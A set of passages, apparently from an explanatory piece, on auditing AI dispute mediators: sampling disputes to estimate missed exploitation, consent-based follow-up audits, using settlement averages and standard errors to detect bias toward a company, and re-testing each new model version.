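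Suppose they also check 500 of the other 8,650 disputes at random and find six cases of exploitation. Their best estimate is that the mediator missed about 100, which happens to be right. But with only six cases found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 225, so the mediator's detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to 91%. This audit would not give an operator enough evidence to advertise an 80% detection rate.

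An auditor could read the full contract, or ask both parties three months later whether they had learned anything that would have changed their minds. This is the real-world equivalent of showing raters the outcome first. The parties have to agree to the audit before the mediation begins, because the auditor will see what they said in private. People who fear the company or the authorities may not answer the auditor's questions.

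Average settlements can reveal a small bias towards a company if it has enough disputes. If settlements in similar disputes have a standard deviation of 600, the average for a company with 1,000 disputes a year has a standard error of about 19. A shift of 50 in the company's favour would be 2.6 standard errors, which is large enough to notice. With only 100 disputes, the standard error would be 60, and the same shift could easily be due to chance. An unusual average is only a reason to investigate, because the company may have hired worse freelancers or written clearer contracts.

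Operators also replace their models often, sometimes several times a year. They need to repeat the whole test on each new version before it takes over, because the old audits covered a different model.
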